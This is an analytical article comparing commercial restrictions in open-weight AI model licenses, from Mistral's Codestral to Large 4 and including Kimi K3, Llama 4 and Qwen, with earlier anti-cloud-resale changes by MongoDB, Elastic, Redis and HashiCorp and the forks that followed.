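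Large 3 may follow the same course. Mistral's documentation marks it as deprecated from 31 October 2026, two days after the release of the Large 4 weights, and directs developers to Large 4 for new projects. Any host can keep Large 3 running as long as customers will pay for it. If Mistral withdraws Large 4 from its API, customers who can't run the model themselves will need a host with Mistral's permission to offer it.

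## Mistral's earlier restrictions, from Codestral to Medium 3.5

Mistral had restricted several models before Large 4. In 2024 it limited what people could use certain weights for, and from December 2025 it instead excluded companies above a certain revenue. The Large 4 license restricts companies only if they or their affiliates sell access to models. As a result, some companies that could not use the earlier models can use Large 4 freely, but others need permission for it even though they could use the earlier ones.

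### Codestral and the Non-Production License

On 29 May 2024 Mistral released Codestral, a coding model with 22 billion parameters, under a new license called the Mistral AI Non-Production License. Clause 3.2, reproduced in Willison's *Codestral*, allows only "testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". A production environment is one where software is in actual use rather than being tested. A company could test how well Codestral completed its programmers' code, but it could not install the model for their everyday use. ETCentric, a technology news site, reported, citing TechCrunch, that the license also banned "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities", with a limited exception for development.

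Clause 3.2 also barred anyone from supplying the model or a derivative in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The ban expressly included hosted services, so a host could not offer Codestral as a free extra to attract customers. It also covered supply "behind a software layer", which would include legal software with the model built into one button. The Large 4 license allows that kind of product. Anyone who wanted to use Codestral in ways its license did not allow had to ask for a separate license, which Mistral could refuse at its sole discretion.

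Accounts of the license differ on whether people could sell code that Codestral had written. ETCentric reported that the license prohibited commercial use of the outputs. However, IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a guide for businesses, quotes a sentence from the license stating that outputs "are not considered as Derivatives", and clause 3.2 restricts only models and derivatives. Under that wording, a hobbyist who wrote a program with Codestral's help could probably sell it. This was of little use to companies, because their employees could not use the model for ordinary work.

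Mistral gave a commercial reason for the license. Mistral AI (2024) wrote that its partners were building "high-margin products" with its models, and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". It wanted businesses that relied on its work to do so on fair terms, and it promised to keep releasing a second family of models under Apache 2.0. The complaint was about companies that sold products based on Mistral's models, but the license also stopped companies that only wanted a coding assistant for their staff.

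Some developers disliked the terms. Willison called them "extremely restrictive". In *License*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, the user mrfakename thanked Mistral for the model and asked whether it planned to switch to Apache 2.0. Someone replied that this was unlikely, listed the two clauses, and advised people to "stay away from these models".

Mistral AI's *Codestral* (2024) records that Mistral retired this version of Codestral from its own service on 16 June 2025. After that, any host that wanted to offer it needed Mistral's agreement, which hosts of Mixtral 8x7B did not need. Not every model with the Codestral name was restricted in this way, since Mistral put Codestral Mamba, a smaller coding model, under Apache 2.0.

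### The Research License

In July 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, under the Mistral Research License. It later used the same license for Pixtral Large, which also takes images, and for the much smaller Ministral 8B. In *Mistral Large 2*, Willison judged the release less open than Meta's Llama 3.1, which had come out the day before, and noted that businesses could still use the model through Mistral's paid API.

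The license allows use only for "Research Purposes", which it defines narrowly. The work has to be personal, scientific or academic research. It also has to be non-profit and non-commercial, with no direct or indirect connection to a business. Mistral AI added examples of what does not qualify:

- use by a company's employees or contractors in their daily tasks
- any activity intended to generate revenue, including a test or a proof of concept
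- any distribution by a commercial entity, paid or free, including through a hosted service

The rule on tests made the Research License stricter than Codestral's license. A bank could try Codestral on its own machines before deciding whether to buy a commercial license. The same trial of Mistral Large 2 would probably have broken the Research License, because the bank would have been running the model for its business. The bank would have had to test it through the API or get Mistral's permission first.

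The limits also apply to outputs. Mistral claims no ownership of what the model writes, but users may use the text or code only for research purposes. If a student used Mistral Large 2 to write part of an app for a university project and later turned the app into a business, the student would have to replace that code or ask Mistral for a license.

The Research License is a full contract with rules on enforcement, unlike the short license for Devstral 2. Mistral can end it at any time if the user breaks a term, and the contract provides no notice period or chance to correct the breach. The user must then stop using the model and permanently delete every copy. Users must also compensate Mistral for claims that arise from their use of the model. French law applies, and the Paris courts have exclusive jurisdiction.

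Under the Research License, a user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes the user's own rights loses the license on the day of filing. This rule covers every kind of intellectual property and ends the whole license, whereas a similar rule in Apache 2.0 covers only patents and ends only the patent license. For example, a novelist studying Mistral Large 2 would have to stop if she sued Mistral claiming that the model infringed the copyright in her books.

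The Research License gives no reason for these limits, but the commercial argument Mistral made for Codestral two months earlier would also apply to Mistral Large 2.

### The revenue cap on Devstral 2

In December 2025, the same month as Large 3, Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters, under a modified MIT license with a revenue cap. It released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0. Large 3 is also licensed under Apache 2.0 and is more than five times the size of Devstral 2, so Mistral was not simply restricting its biggest models.

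Mistral AI's license grants the broad MIT permission to everyone except companies whose worldwide consolidated revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. For a company with steady sales, that is $240 million a year. Companies below the cap can do anything the MIT license allows, including selling access to the model.

Because the test uses revenue from a single month, a company can lose its rights and get them back. A toy maker with revenue of $10 million in most months and $30 million in December would have no right to use the model in January but would regain it in February. The license has no grace period for this. A growing company would lose its rights permanently, and might have to remove the model from a product that was selling well.

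Companies above the cap may not exercise "any rights" under the license, so they can't test the model on their own machines, which the Non-Production License had allowed for companies of any size. The restriction also covers users whose employer exceeds the cap. Read literally, it bars an engineer at a large company from running Devstral 2 at home as a hobby and a scientist at a big university hospital from studying it. Mistral probably wasn't thinking of either case, but the Research License would have allowed both.

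The word "consolidated" also leaves unclear whether a subsidiary must count its parent's revenue. Consolidated accounts combine a company's revenue with that of its subsidiaries, so a parent cannot stay below the cap by moving sales to them. But a small subsidiary of a large group could argue that "your company" means the subsidiary alone. The Large 4 license avoids this argument by referring to affiliates.

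The revenue cap extends to derivatives and to works that combine the model with something else, whoever supplies them. A start-up could train Devstral 2 further on code for medical devices and sell the resulting weights, but its most promising customers, the large device makers, would exceed the cap and each need a license from Mistral to use them. The sentence extending the cap refers to a "restriction in (b)", although the license numbers its paragraphs 1 and 2. The reference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft and clearly means the revenue cap.

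A host with revenue below the cap of $20 million a month may run Devstral 2 and sell access to it, and the license doesn't limit the size of the host's customers. A large company could therefore send its requests to a small host without ever handling the weights. Mistral could object that the customer is still "using" the model, a right the license withholds from large companies. But the customer only receives answers, and the host copies and runs the model under a valid license.

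Mistral did not explain the cap in the license, but it gave large companies two paid alternatives. They can ask its sales department for a commercial license, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's hosted service.

Much of the reaction was about the license terms. Willison, in *Devstral 2*, called the license "janky". VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source* described the licensing as "Open-ish" and contrasted it with the "no fine print" terms of the smaller model. The Stack put the cap in its headline, *Mistral's latest open-weights coding model has a new license with revenue limits*.

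### What the Medium 3.5 license says

Mistral Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model for chat, reasoning and coding, followed in late April 2026, also under a modified MIT license. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* described this as a break with the Apache license of Large 3 and Small 4. Mistral had already made that change for Devstral 2, a specialised model, but Medium 3.5 was general-purpose, and Mistral had promised in January 2025 to release models of that kind under Apache 2.0.

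Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, describes the Medium 3.5 license as covering "both commercial and non-commercial use with exceptions for companies with large revenue". Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, the page for its hosted trial version, also lists the model as ready for commercial use. Some descriptions of the license are wrong, including one from AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. It told readers that the license "prohibits commercial use" and that even a freelancer could not use the model to automate paid work, which Mistral allows.

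The model card does not define "large" revenue. LLM Reference's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, a catalogue entry, gives the limit as $20 million a month, the same as for Devstral 2. The catalogue is not entirely reliable, since it dates the release of the weights to about 22 May, but Mistral had already posted a notice about a fix to the published files on 1 May. Still, the figure fits the file list in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, which shows a license of 1.7 kilobytes, about as long as the one for Devstral 2. Mistral most likely reused that text, in which case the rules on employers and derivatives also apply to Medium 3.5. Companies with monthly revenue near $20 million would need to check the license file before using the model.

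A cap on large companies made commercial sense for a model of Medium 3.5's size. Without it, a large company could easily have run the model itself and paid Mistral nothing. The weights are about 134 gigabytes, and one user on Hugging Face reported running the model on two workstation GPUs at about 30 tokens per second. Few users can run Large 4 themselves, so Mistral competes with hosts for customers. This may be part of why Mistral moved the restriction from large companies to hosts, but that is an inference from the models' sizes, and Mistral has not given this explanation.

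Developers' reactions to Medium 3.5 were mixed. One discussion on the Hugging Face page *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* is titled "This modified MIT stinks." Others welcomed the model, especially because it was large and "dense," meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A few thread titles are weak evidence of what most developers thought, but they suggest that the license did not dominate the discussion as it had with Devstral 2.

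### Three companies under five licenses

Suppose a software firm with ten employees wants to build a model into fixed functions of a product it sells. A carmaker with billions in revenue wants to run a coding assistant on its own servers for its engineers. A small host, with revenue far below $20 million a month, wants to sell API access. Neither the software firm nor the carmaker has an affiliate that sells access to models. The table shows whether each company could go ahead without asking Mistral.

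| License | Software firm | Carmaker | Small host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Production License (Codestral) | No, testing only | No, testing only | No, testing only |
| Research License (Mistral Large 2) | No | No | No |
| Modified MIT (Devstral 2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modified MIT (Medium 3.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License (Large 4) | Yes | Yes | No |

Apache 2.0 would allow all three. The answers for Medium 3.5 do not depend on the exact cap, because the carmaker's revenue is very large and the other two companies' revenues are small.

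The software firm has been able to use Mistral's restricted models commercially since Devstral 2. Under the Large 4 license, it can also pass $20 million a month in revenue without losing the model. If the firm were sold, it could lose access to a revenue-capped model if the buyer had high revenue, or to Large 4 if the buyer sold access to models.

The carmaker gains the most from the Large 4 terms. Under all the earlier restricted licenses, it had to negotiate with Mistral or use someone else's service, which might not be acceptable for confidential designs. It can now download Mistral's flagship, train it further on its own code and give it to every engineer without paying Mistral. It could also buy a fine-tuned version from a supplier, which the cap on derivatives would have prevented. As with any chat product, its position would be less certain if it put an open-ended assistant in its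 cars.

These terms fit how Mistral promotes Large 4. In the release announcement, Mistral promised that open models would let enterprises and institutions "own, customize, and control their AI". It could hardly have offered this to banks and manufacturers under a license that excluded them for being too large. They may still pay Mistral, for example for support or for use of its cloud.

The small host, by contrast, could sell access to Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 without permission, but it needs a separate license for Large 4, however little it earns. The big cloud companies gain nothing from the change, because their revenue was already far above the cap. The new condition therefore mainly affects smaller hosts, including the European ones that KIberblick mentions.

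The revenue cap left small hosts free to run Medium 3.5, but Mistral's Hugging Face page for the model showed at one point that none of the hosts connected to the site was running it. Mistral has since marked Medium 3.5 as deprecated from 31 October 2026 (Mistral AI, *Mistral Medium 3.5*, 2026) and directs its users to Large 4, as it does users of Large 3.

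## Conditions on commercial use in Kimi K3, Llama and Qwen

Three months before Mistral published the Large 4 weights, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, under a license that singles out companies selling access to models. According to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*, analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the computing costs, so most customers need a host, as they do for Large 4. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope openness and revenue at once but new US ban risks* reports that Moonshot first offered K3 only on its own platform, from 16 July 2026, and then released the weights as a 1.56-terabyte download.

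Unlike Mistral's condition, Moonshot's exempts hosts with little revenue. Meta and Alibaba have instead required any company with enough users to negotiate, whatever its business.

### The Kimi K3 license

In the K3 license, Moonshot AI gives anyone permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", as the MIT license does, and then adds conditions. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if both of these are true:

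- The company or one of its affiliates operates a model-as-a-service business.
- The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over any consecutive 12 months.

A company with no such business in its group doesn't need the agreement, however large it is, and neither does a host below the revenue threshold.

Moonshot's revenue threshold for Kimi K3 is much lower than the $20 million cap Mistral AI set for Devstral 2, because Moonshot counts revenue over a whole year and Mistral counted a single month. A host with steady sales reaches it at about $1.7 million a month. Revenue from unrelated businesses counts too, so a publisher that earned $50 million a year from magazines and $100,000 from an API service would need an agreement to use K3 commercially.

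The 12 months do not have to match a calendar year. For example, a host might earn $6 million from January to June, $11 million from July to December, and $10 million in the following six months. It would need an agreement because it earned $21 million from July to June, even though it earned only $17 million in the first calendar year. Read literally, "any" also includes periods long past, so a host that once exceeded the threshold would still need an agreement after its revenue fell below it. Moonshot may not have intended this reading, which the wording "the preceding 12 months" would have ruled out.

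Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and judged that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. If so, the exemption mainly helps start-ups and very small hosts.

Moonshot also sets a display requirement for companies in any line of business. If a commercial product that uses K3 has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must display "Kimi K3" prominently in the product's interface. The $20 million is one product's revenue in one month, so this threshold is far higher than the one for the agreement.

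Neither requirement applies to internal use, which Moonshot AI defines as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A large cloud company could use K3 to search its own engineering documents without an agreement. It would need one if its engineers used K3 to write code that it sold, because customers would then receive the model's output. Companies that get K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" are also exempt. An app with 200 million users that bought access from a certified host would not have to display the name.

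### How closely Mistral's wording follows Moonshot's

The table sets the K3 license beside KIberblick's account of the Large 4 license.

| | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Access that counts as a service | Third parties can run or fine-tune a language model, for example through an API | Third parties can reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint |
| Control the third parties have | "Meaningful control" over inputs, parameters or training data | The same |
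| Products that do not count | End-user products with the model solely inside "specific features or harnesses" | Products with the model built into particular functions |
| Forwarding requests to other hosts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Affiliates' businesses | Count | Count |
| Revenue threshold | $20 million over any 12 consecutive months | None |
| What needs an agreement | Any commercial purpose | Any commercial use |
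| Internal use | Exempt | Free |
| Duty to show the model's name | For very large products | None |

The two definitions list the same three kinds of control and then the same two exclusions, all in the same order. The English phrase that KIberblick quotes from Mistral's license, "meaningful control over the inputs", appears word for word in Moonshot's. Mistral probably adapted Moonshot's text, although both companies could have drawn on an earlier one.

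If Mistral did adapt the K3 license, the K3 wording is useful evidence of what the unclear passages in Mistral's license mean. Mistral's license leaves unclear whether a company that hosts only other developers' models has a model-as-a-service business. Under the K3 license it does, because the definition refers to "language model inference" (running a trained model to get answers) in general, not just to Kimi K3. Moonshot also requires the agreement for "any commercial purpose", not only for hosting K3. Both points support KIberblick's wide reading of Mistral's condition over Maier's narrower one.

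The K3 license also suggests how Mistral might treat a cloud company that sells access to other models and wants Large 4 only for internal work. Moonshot's exemption for internal use is separate from its definition of model as a service, so the exemption also covers hosts. If Mistral kept that structure, the cloud company could use Large 4 internally without asking permission, and KIberblick's statements about hosts and internal use would not conflict. Which internal uses were allowed would depend on whether Mistral also kept Moonshot's strict definition of internal use.

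For chat products, the important word in K3's exclusion is "harnesses", meaning the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools, as in a coding agent that can open files and run tests. Someone selling a coding agent built on K3 has a good argument that the exclusion covers it, even though customers can type any request they like. The seller of a general chat app could make the same argument less confidently, since a plain chat window adds little to the model. KIberblick's summary of Mistral's exclusion mentions only built-in functions. If Mistral's text also omits "harnesses", sellers of coding agents are in a weaker position with Large 4 than with K3.

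These comparisons can't settle what Mistral's license means. Mistral may have changed some words on purpose, and a court would interpret the text that Mistral published.

The most important difference for hosts is that the Large 4 license, unlike K3's, has no revenue threshold. If the definitions match, every company that needs an agreement for K3 would also need a license to use Large 4 in the same way, but small hosts need permission only for Large 4.

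### What Moonshot charges hosts

Mistral has published no price for its separate license, but press reports give some idea of what Moonshot wants for K3. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relays a Reuters report from August that Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3 services. Reuters' unnamed sources said that the talks were at an early stage and that Moonshot had outlined similar terms to other major customers.

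When the weights came out, Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A 30 percent share would take $4.50 of the $15 output price, leaving the host $10.50 to cover its GPUs, staff and profit. The seven providers' individual terms are not public, but a host paying such a share would find it hard to undercut Moonshot.

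At least one of the three American companies, Amazon, went ahead. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), published on 21 September by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that K3 was available on Amazon Bedrock and that the rumored revenue sharing had taken effect, with Moonshot's share depending on customers' usage. Alibaba Cloud had reached a similar arrangement. Smaller companies have signed too, including the Chinese IT firm Chinasoft International, which disclosed its agreement in July, according to Outlook Business.

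These deals show that a developer can earn income from a condition on hosts without keeping its model off the big platforms. They are weaker evidence of what Mistral could charge, because K3's output tokens cost about seven times as much as Large 4's on the developers' own services. The same percentage would bring Mistral much less per token.

### Kimi K2's naming duty

Moonshot's license for its previous model family, Kimi K2, required much less. Its "only modification" to the MIT license was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" (Moonshot AI, 2025). Hosts of any size could sell access without an agreement. IntuitionLabs found the same clause in the licenses for the original K2 model, its September 2025 update and the K2 Thinking model.

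With K3, Moonshot kept this duty and its thresholds, and added the agreement for hosts. Hosts thereby lost a right they had under the K2 license, as they did when Mistral moved from Large 3 to Large 4. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made a smaller move away from a standard license. It released M1 under Apache 2.0, then required large users of M2 to display that model's name, with thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $30 million in annual recurring revenue.

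KIberblick reported that Moonshot intended to release a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November 2026. A host planning to offer it can't assume the K3 license will apply, because Moonshot has already changed its terms once between versions.

### Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-72B

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under its own "community license". As IntuitionLabs explains, a company must request a license from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. All the group's products count, whether or not they use Llama.

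Meta's test counts users only in that one month. A company that had 600 million users in March 2025 and has 900 million now does not need to ask Meta for a license, while one that had 800 million and has since lost half of them still does. The restriction therefore affects only the few companies that were already above the threshold when Meta released the model. Other companies know from the start that it doesn't apply to them, which is an advantage over K3's moving 12-month period.

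Smaller companies still have duties under the Llama 4 license. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama", for example on a website or in the documentation. Developers who use Llama 4's outputs to train another model and distribute the result must start that model's name with "Llama". Meta's original Llama 2 license banned using the outputs to improve other large language models.

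Meta's geographical restriction is more serious for European companies. Its license does not cover multimodal Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, for people domiciled in the EU or companies whose principal place of business is there. End users of products that incorporate such a model are exempt. A French shopper may therefore use an American company's Llama-based assistant, but a French retailer may not download the weights to build its own, and a French hosting company of any size may not sell access to the model.

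Tencent, the Chinese technology company, excludes even more places from its Hunyuan license, which does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Like Meta, Tencent measures a licensee's size at the model's release date, but its threshold for Hunyuan-A13B, released in June 2025, is 100 million monthly users. It also bans using the outputs to improve other AI models.

Alibaba also chose a threshold of 100 million monthly users for Qwen2.5-72B, but this threshold continues to apply after the model's release. A company whose product passes that number has to request a license from Alibaba, even if the product was small when the company adopted the model. The license also requires a label such as "Built with Qwen", but only when someone uses the model or its outputs to create or improve another model that they distribute.

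Alibaba dropped these conditions for Qwen3, releasing every model, including the largest, under Apache 2.0. Companies with more than 100 million users can therefore use Qwen3 without asking Alibaba for permission, and hosts can sell access to it. The 100-million-user threshold still applies to Qwen2.5-72B. IntuitionLabs' September 2026 survey listed no later Meta model without Meta's own user threshold, and still gave Llama 4 as the company's current entry.

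### Alternatives for a host that cannot get Large 4

If Mistral refuses a host, the harm depends partly on which other models the host can offer. The figures below come from KIberblick, which reports independent scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and from Mistral's own comparisons on FrontierCode 2.0 and the Cyber Index. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, and the Cyber Index measures how well a model finds and repairs security flaws.

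| Model | Intelligence Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 19.7% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 19.3% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 17.8% | 36% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | Not given | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | Not given | 17.3% | 41% |

Large 4 has a small lead in coding on these figures, but a host could replace it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and lose little or no quality. DeepSeek's model also costs less to use, averaging $0.60 per Intelligence Index task according to KIberblick, against $2.06 for Large 4 and $5.01 for GLM-5.3. Customers who want a European model would be harder to satisfy, since Mistral promotes Large 4 as a model trained in Europe.

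Whether a host may sell access to these models without permission depends on the license for each version. Indirect evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 may have a permissive license. Its developer, Z.ai, released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 under the plain MIT license, whereas commercial users of an earlier GLM model had to register. But developers can change their terms between models, as Moonshot and Mistral did when they added conditions after Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3. Z.ai's record is also not evidence about DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which come from other developers. If at least one of these models has a permissive license, hosts can turn down an expensive offer from Mistral and still sell a strong model.

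### A small host and a very large app

In this example, the small host in Lyon has revenue of $3 million a year and no affiliates, while an American photo-sharing app has had 800 million monthly users since before Llama 4 came out. The app's owner wants to run a model on its own servers to write captions for users' photos, and no company in its group sells access to models. Because Qwen2.5-72B works only with text, the app would use it to summarize users' comments instead.

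| Model | Small host in Lyon | Photo-sharing app |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Needs a license | No license needed |
| Kimi K3 | No agreement needed | No agreement needed, but must show the name |
| Kimi K2 | No agreement needed | No agreement needed, but must show the name |
| Llama 4, multimodal | Excluded as an EU company | Must request a license |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No license needed | Must request a license |

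Mistral's test depends on the line of business, so it applies to the company that competes with Mistral's own API. It does not apply to the app, which could process billions of photos with the model and pay Mistral nothing. The app would otherwise have been a very valuable API customer, and it can easily afford a fee.

Size thresholds like Alibaba's have the opposite effect. The app has to negotiate even though it doesn't sell access to the model, while the Lyon host can compete with the developer for free. One host with $3 million in revenue takes little business from anyone, but fifty could together take a lot without any of them reaching the threshold.

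Moonshot requires an agreement only from companies that are both large and in the hosting business, so neither company needs one. The requirement reaches the large hosts, which have the most customers and can afford to pay, while Moonshot gets publicity instead of money from the app. The drawback for hosts comes as they grow. If the Lyon company did well with K3 and approached $20 million in annual revenue, it would need an agreement to keep offering the model when many of its customers already relied on it. Moonshot could then ask for a high price. With Large 4, the host has to negotiate before it has any customers for the model, when it can still walk away with little loss.

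If the app's owner also began selling API access to a different model, it would need Moonshot's agreement to keep using K3 for captions, because its revenue is far above $20 million. It would probably also need Mistral's permission to keep using Large 4. The new business would not change the owner's position under the Qwen license, because the app already exceeds that license's user limit.

K3 has the better terms for the Lyon host but needs more hardware. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about 50% more than those of the standard version of Large 4.

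## Software licenses written against cloud resale, from MongoDB to HashiCorp

License conditions aimed at hosts are older than open-weight models. Between 2018 and 2024, four makers of server software changed their licenses because other companies, mostly cloud providers, were selling services based on that software. MongoDB and Redis make databases, Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool for setting up and managing cloud infrastructure. All four had published their main product under an open-source license while offering paid versions or hosted services of their own.

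### The complaint about unpaid use

Under an open-source license, a cloud company can install a database on its own machines and rent it out without paying the developer. MongoDB complained in its *Server Side Public License FAQ* that large cloud vendors "capture all the value but contribute nothing back to the community", and said it had spent more than $300 million on research and development over a decade. Mistral made much the same argument when it restricted Codestral in 2024.

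Elastic's dispute was with Amazon, which had launched Amazon Elasticsearch Service in 2015. In a January 2021 post titled *Amazon*, Elastic's founder objected to Amazon's unauthorized use of the Elasticsearch name and its lack of collaboration. Elastic had already sued over the trademark, and the companies settled in February 2022.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, replied in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it had sent its changes back to Elastic's project, and listed nine of them. It also counted more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library that Elasticsearch is built on.

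Code records support Elastic on how much of the work it did. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) compared who wrote the code before and after each license change. In the year before Elastic's change, regular contributors on its staff wrote 96 percent of the lines added to Elasticsearch, and regular outside contributors wrote less than 1 percent.

Redis had a weaker case. In the year before its change, twelve regular contributors from other companies made 319 commits (recorded changes to the code), while six Redis employees made 164. The employees added more lines, but Foster found that a few large changes inflated their total. The outside contributors worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, so some of the cloud companies profiting from the software were also helping to write it, and Redis was selling their work too.

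### MongoDB's duty to publish the whole service

MongoDB had used the AGPL, an open-source license that requires anyone who runs a modified version of a program for others over a network to offer those users the modified source code. The requirement did not apply to hosts that ran MongoDB unmodified.

On 16 October 2018 MongoDB replaced the AGPL with its own Server Side Public License (SSPL). Under section 13, a company that offers the program to third parties as a service must publish the code of everything it uses to provide that service, including management, monitoring, backup and hosting software. The code must be free of charge, licensed under the SSPL, and complete enough for someone else to run the same service.

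*Moving Away from Open Source* (2024), by the law firm Goodwin, points out that the SSPL does not forbid hosting. But its requirement to publish code is burdensome enough that hosts are likely to seek a commercial license instead. A large cloud company would have to publish the code that runs its business. A host that had bought its backup program from another company probably could not comply, because it would have no right to publish that company's code. A host that can and will publish everything, however, needs no permission from MongoDB. The accounts of the Large 4 license describe no such alternative to Mistral's agreement.

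MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative for approval. Its co-founder Eliot Horowitz told the reviewers that the company had not changed its license in order to sell more commercial licenses, since its business focused on subscriptions and its own hosted service, Atlas (Horowitz, 2019, *Approval*). MongoDB withdrew the submission when it became clear that the OSI would not approve the license.

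The Open Source Initiative's board later published *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, after Elastic had also adopted the license. The board called such licenses "fauxpen" because companies presented them as open after taking away users' rights, including the right to use the program in any field. It accepted that a company might need a proprietary license for business reasons, but objected to the company calling the result open source.

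### Elastic's ban and Redis's required agreement

Elastic released the Elastic License 2.0 on 3 February 2021 and let users choose between it and the SSPL. The new license is much shorter and allows people to use, change and redistribute the software. They may not offer it to third parties "as a hosted or managed service" that gives access to a substantial set of its features, bypass the license keys for paid features, or remove notices. Elastic said in its FAQ that it started by allowing everything and added as few protections against abuse as it could.

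The Elastic License restricts an activity, while Mistral's condition restricts a kind of company. Under the Elastic License, a cloud company may use Elasticsearch to search its own sales records, even if it sells many other hosted products. Under the wider reading of Mistral's condition, a company that sells access to any model needs a license for every commercial use of Large 4. The Elastic License is stricter about free services. It bars a university from hosting the software for outside researchers even without charge, while Mistral's condition covers only commercial use.

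A user who breaks Elastic's terms loses the license automatically, but regains it retroactively by stopping within 30 days of Elastic's first notice. Neither KIberblick nor 日本時事新聞 reports a similar rule for Large 4.

Redis had used the permissive BSD license. On 20 March 2024 it announced that all versions from 7.4 onward would be available under either the SSPL or its own Redis Source Available License, which bars users from offering the software as a managed service. Redis (2024) told cloud companies they could deliver the new version "only after agreeing to licensing terms with Redis". Mistral now places a similar requirement on hosts. Microsoft backed the change in the announcement and said its customers would continue to get Redis on Azure.

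### HashiCorp's four-year limit

On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp moved future versions of Terraform and its other products from the open-source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB had developed in 2013. The Business Source License's standard text allows copying, modification and any use outside production, and a developer that adopts it can add a grant permitting some production use.

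HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) permits production use, except for offering the software to third parties, hosted or embedded in a product, to compete with HashiCorp's paid versions. An offering competes if customers pay for it, even if only for support, and it overlaps significantly with what HashiCorp sells. A bank can therefore run Terraform to manage its servers, but a start-up cannot sell a hosted Terraform service that does the same job as HashiCorp's. A product that does not compete when first released will not count as competing if HashiCorp later adds features to its software.

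HashiCorp's restriction on each version ends four years after publication, when the version moves to the Mozilla license. A rival can then sell services based on it, though by then HashiCorp will have released much newer versions. The accounts of the Large 4 license mention no expiry date for Mistral's condition. Four years would be a long wait for a language model, since Mistral marked Large 3 as deprecated less than eleven months after releasing it.

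### The users' complaint

Users objected that companies had changed the terms after others had come to depend on the software. In a manifesto that Willison (2023) quoted a week after HashiCorp's announcement, Terraform users who opposed the change called the company's terms "vague" and argued that every business using Terraform now had to wonder whether it counted as a competitor. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported the manifesto by the time its backers launched a fork, according to Foster. HashiCorp last updated the text of its grant that October. The current definitions address part of the complaint about vagueness, but companies still have to judge what "significantly overlaps" means.

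Two of the companies had also broken explicit promises. Elastic wrote in April 2018 that it would never change the license of its Apache-licensed code, and AWS pointed this out when Elastic changed it. Redis promised the same year to keep its database under the BSD license. A critic quoted by Data Center Knowledge called this pattern the "rights ratchet business model", in which a company uses open source to build a market and then makes the product proprietary. Outside contributors had a further grievance, because they had given their work to a public project and now had to accept the new terms to use later versions.

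The companies could not withdraw the old versions. MongoDB's earlier releases stayed under the AGPL. Redis confirmed that people could use its older releases indefinitely under the BSD license, and promised to keep supplying critical security fixes for those releases until version 9.0. HashiCorp told competitors that they could not use its future fixes, including security patches. A company that sold a service based on the old code therefore had to maintain that code alone or with others.

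### The forks

Many of them shared the work through a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of existing code. The table gives dates from Foster's March 2026 timeline for the license changes, the main forks and the return to an open-source option.

| Software | License change | Main fork | Open-source option restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | None | None listed |
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | August 2024 |
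| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | None listed |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | May 2025 |

Amazon forked Elasticsearch 7.10.2 to create OpenSearch, which let it continue its own service under the Apache license. Only nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the fork later contributed to OpenSearch, five of them as Amazon employees. In OpenSearch's first year, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80 percent of the added lines. Their share had fallen to 63 percent in the year before September 2024, when Amazon transferred the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software projects. A year later, the foundation reported in *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary* that annual downloads had risen 78 percent and total downloads had passed one billion.

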